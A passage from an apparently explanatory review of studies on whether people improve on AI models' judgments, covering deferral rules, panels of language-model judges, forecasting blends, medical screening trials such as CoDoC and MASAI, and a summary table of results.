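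When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. A test that let people use the full output however they chose could therefore have shown no gain, even with a model that a deferral rule can improve. After practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

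Adding more AI raters is a poor substitute for adding people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 language models on pairs of sentences that many people had already labeled, often disagreeing, to see how well the models could reproduce the proportion of people who chose each label. On three tasks, the whole panel matched these proportions only as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels would, because the models' errors overlap.

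The squared error of an average of m independent human labels is proportional to 1/m. If the panel is as accurate as 3.4 human labels, the best weighted average of the panel and three new labels is as accurate as 6.4, which cuts the panel's squared error by nearly half. The panel is then only slightly more accurate than three ordinary people. But the target is itself a distribution of human opinion, which gives people an advantage they wouldn't have in judging facts.

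### Deferral and trials in medicine

The clearest deferral probe on a frozen model is an older one from medical imaging. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to trust a diagnostic model's confidence score and when to defer to clinicians. It needs only the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For three of the five commercial tuberculosis screening systems tested, CoDoC produced 5% to 15% fewer false positives than the AI alone, with the same number of missed cases. The data were retrospective.

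Prospective trials usually compare a human working with AI against standard practice, rather than against the AI alone. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The results published in 2025 show 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and 44% fewer readings. The trial is good evidence for replacing standard practice with the combined system. But because no group of women had the AI decide alone, it can't show whether the radiologists corrected the AI's errors or would have done better to leave its decisions unchanged.

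The chest X-ray study, in which radiologists' answers added information to eight algorithms, did make that comparison, but with older image classifiers.

### Which models have no published probe

The language models in these tests, such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the strongest. There seems to be no published deferral rule or residual model, trained with people's own answers, for the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for their coding or research agents. For those agents, each case is a long series of actions, and the true outcome may take weeks to establish. A claim that a current flagship model is efficient relative to experts in some field would currently rest on average scores.

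Chess programs have been far ahead of people for decades. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 recent studies of chess by topic and found that few examine whether people and programs complement each other. They also warn that an improvement in human play doesn't show that a person adds anything to the program. The centaur experiment came closer to testing this, but it used a program in place of the human.

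The table sets the results side by side.

| Study | Type of test | Result against the model alone | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Deferral by AI confidence, 1,918 sentences | 89.3% against 87.7% | The fact-checker is not efficient relative to a majority of online raters. The threshold was not tested on new sentences. |
| Xu and colleagues | Deferral by confidence, 952 questions | 69.3% against 68.9% | Little or no gain from a crowd that was weaker even on the AI's least confident answers |
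| Alur and colleagues, busy markets | Weighted average with market price, 1,610 questions | Brier 0.106 against 0.126 | The forecaster is not efficient relative to traders |
| Alur and colleagues, easier questions | The same, 76 questions | Brier 0.079 against 0.075 | Very little, because the sample is small and the system may already have seen the price |
| Alur and colleagues, hedging | Residual correction from the output alone, 498 questions | Brier 0.1076 against 0.1140 | Uncorrected language-model forecasts have a bias that a person can predict |
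| *ForecastGym* | Blend with market price at fixed weights | Brier 0.179 against 0.217 | Four language models are not efficient relative to the market, which does better still by itself |
| *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* | Combining forecasts afterwards | No gain in any human-AI pair | Combining forecasts this way doesn't help. A learned weighting might. |
| *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* | Correlation of errors | No direct comparison, because the baseline is the human | People could correct the model on survey experiments. The ForecastBench result is unclear. |
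| Baek and colleagues | Free human-AI team, 69 people, three games | 0.534 against 0.482 | People can improve on the agent, probably in part by spotting its errors |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Deferral by model score, tuberculosis | 5% to 15% fewer false positives for three of five systems | Some commercial systems are not efficient relative to clinicians |
| MASAI trial | AI triage with radiologists, about 106,000 women | No group with the AI alone | The combined system detects more cancers than standard reading, but efficiency remains untested |
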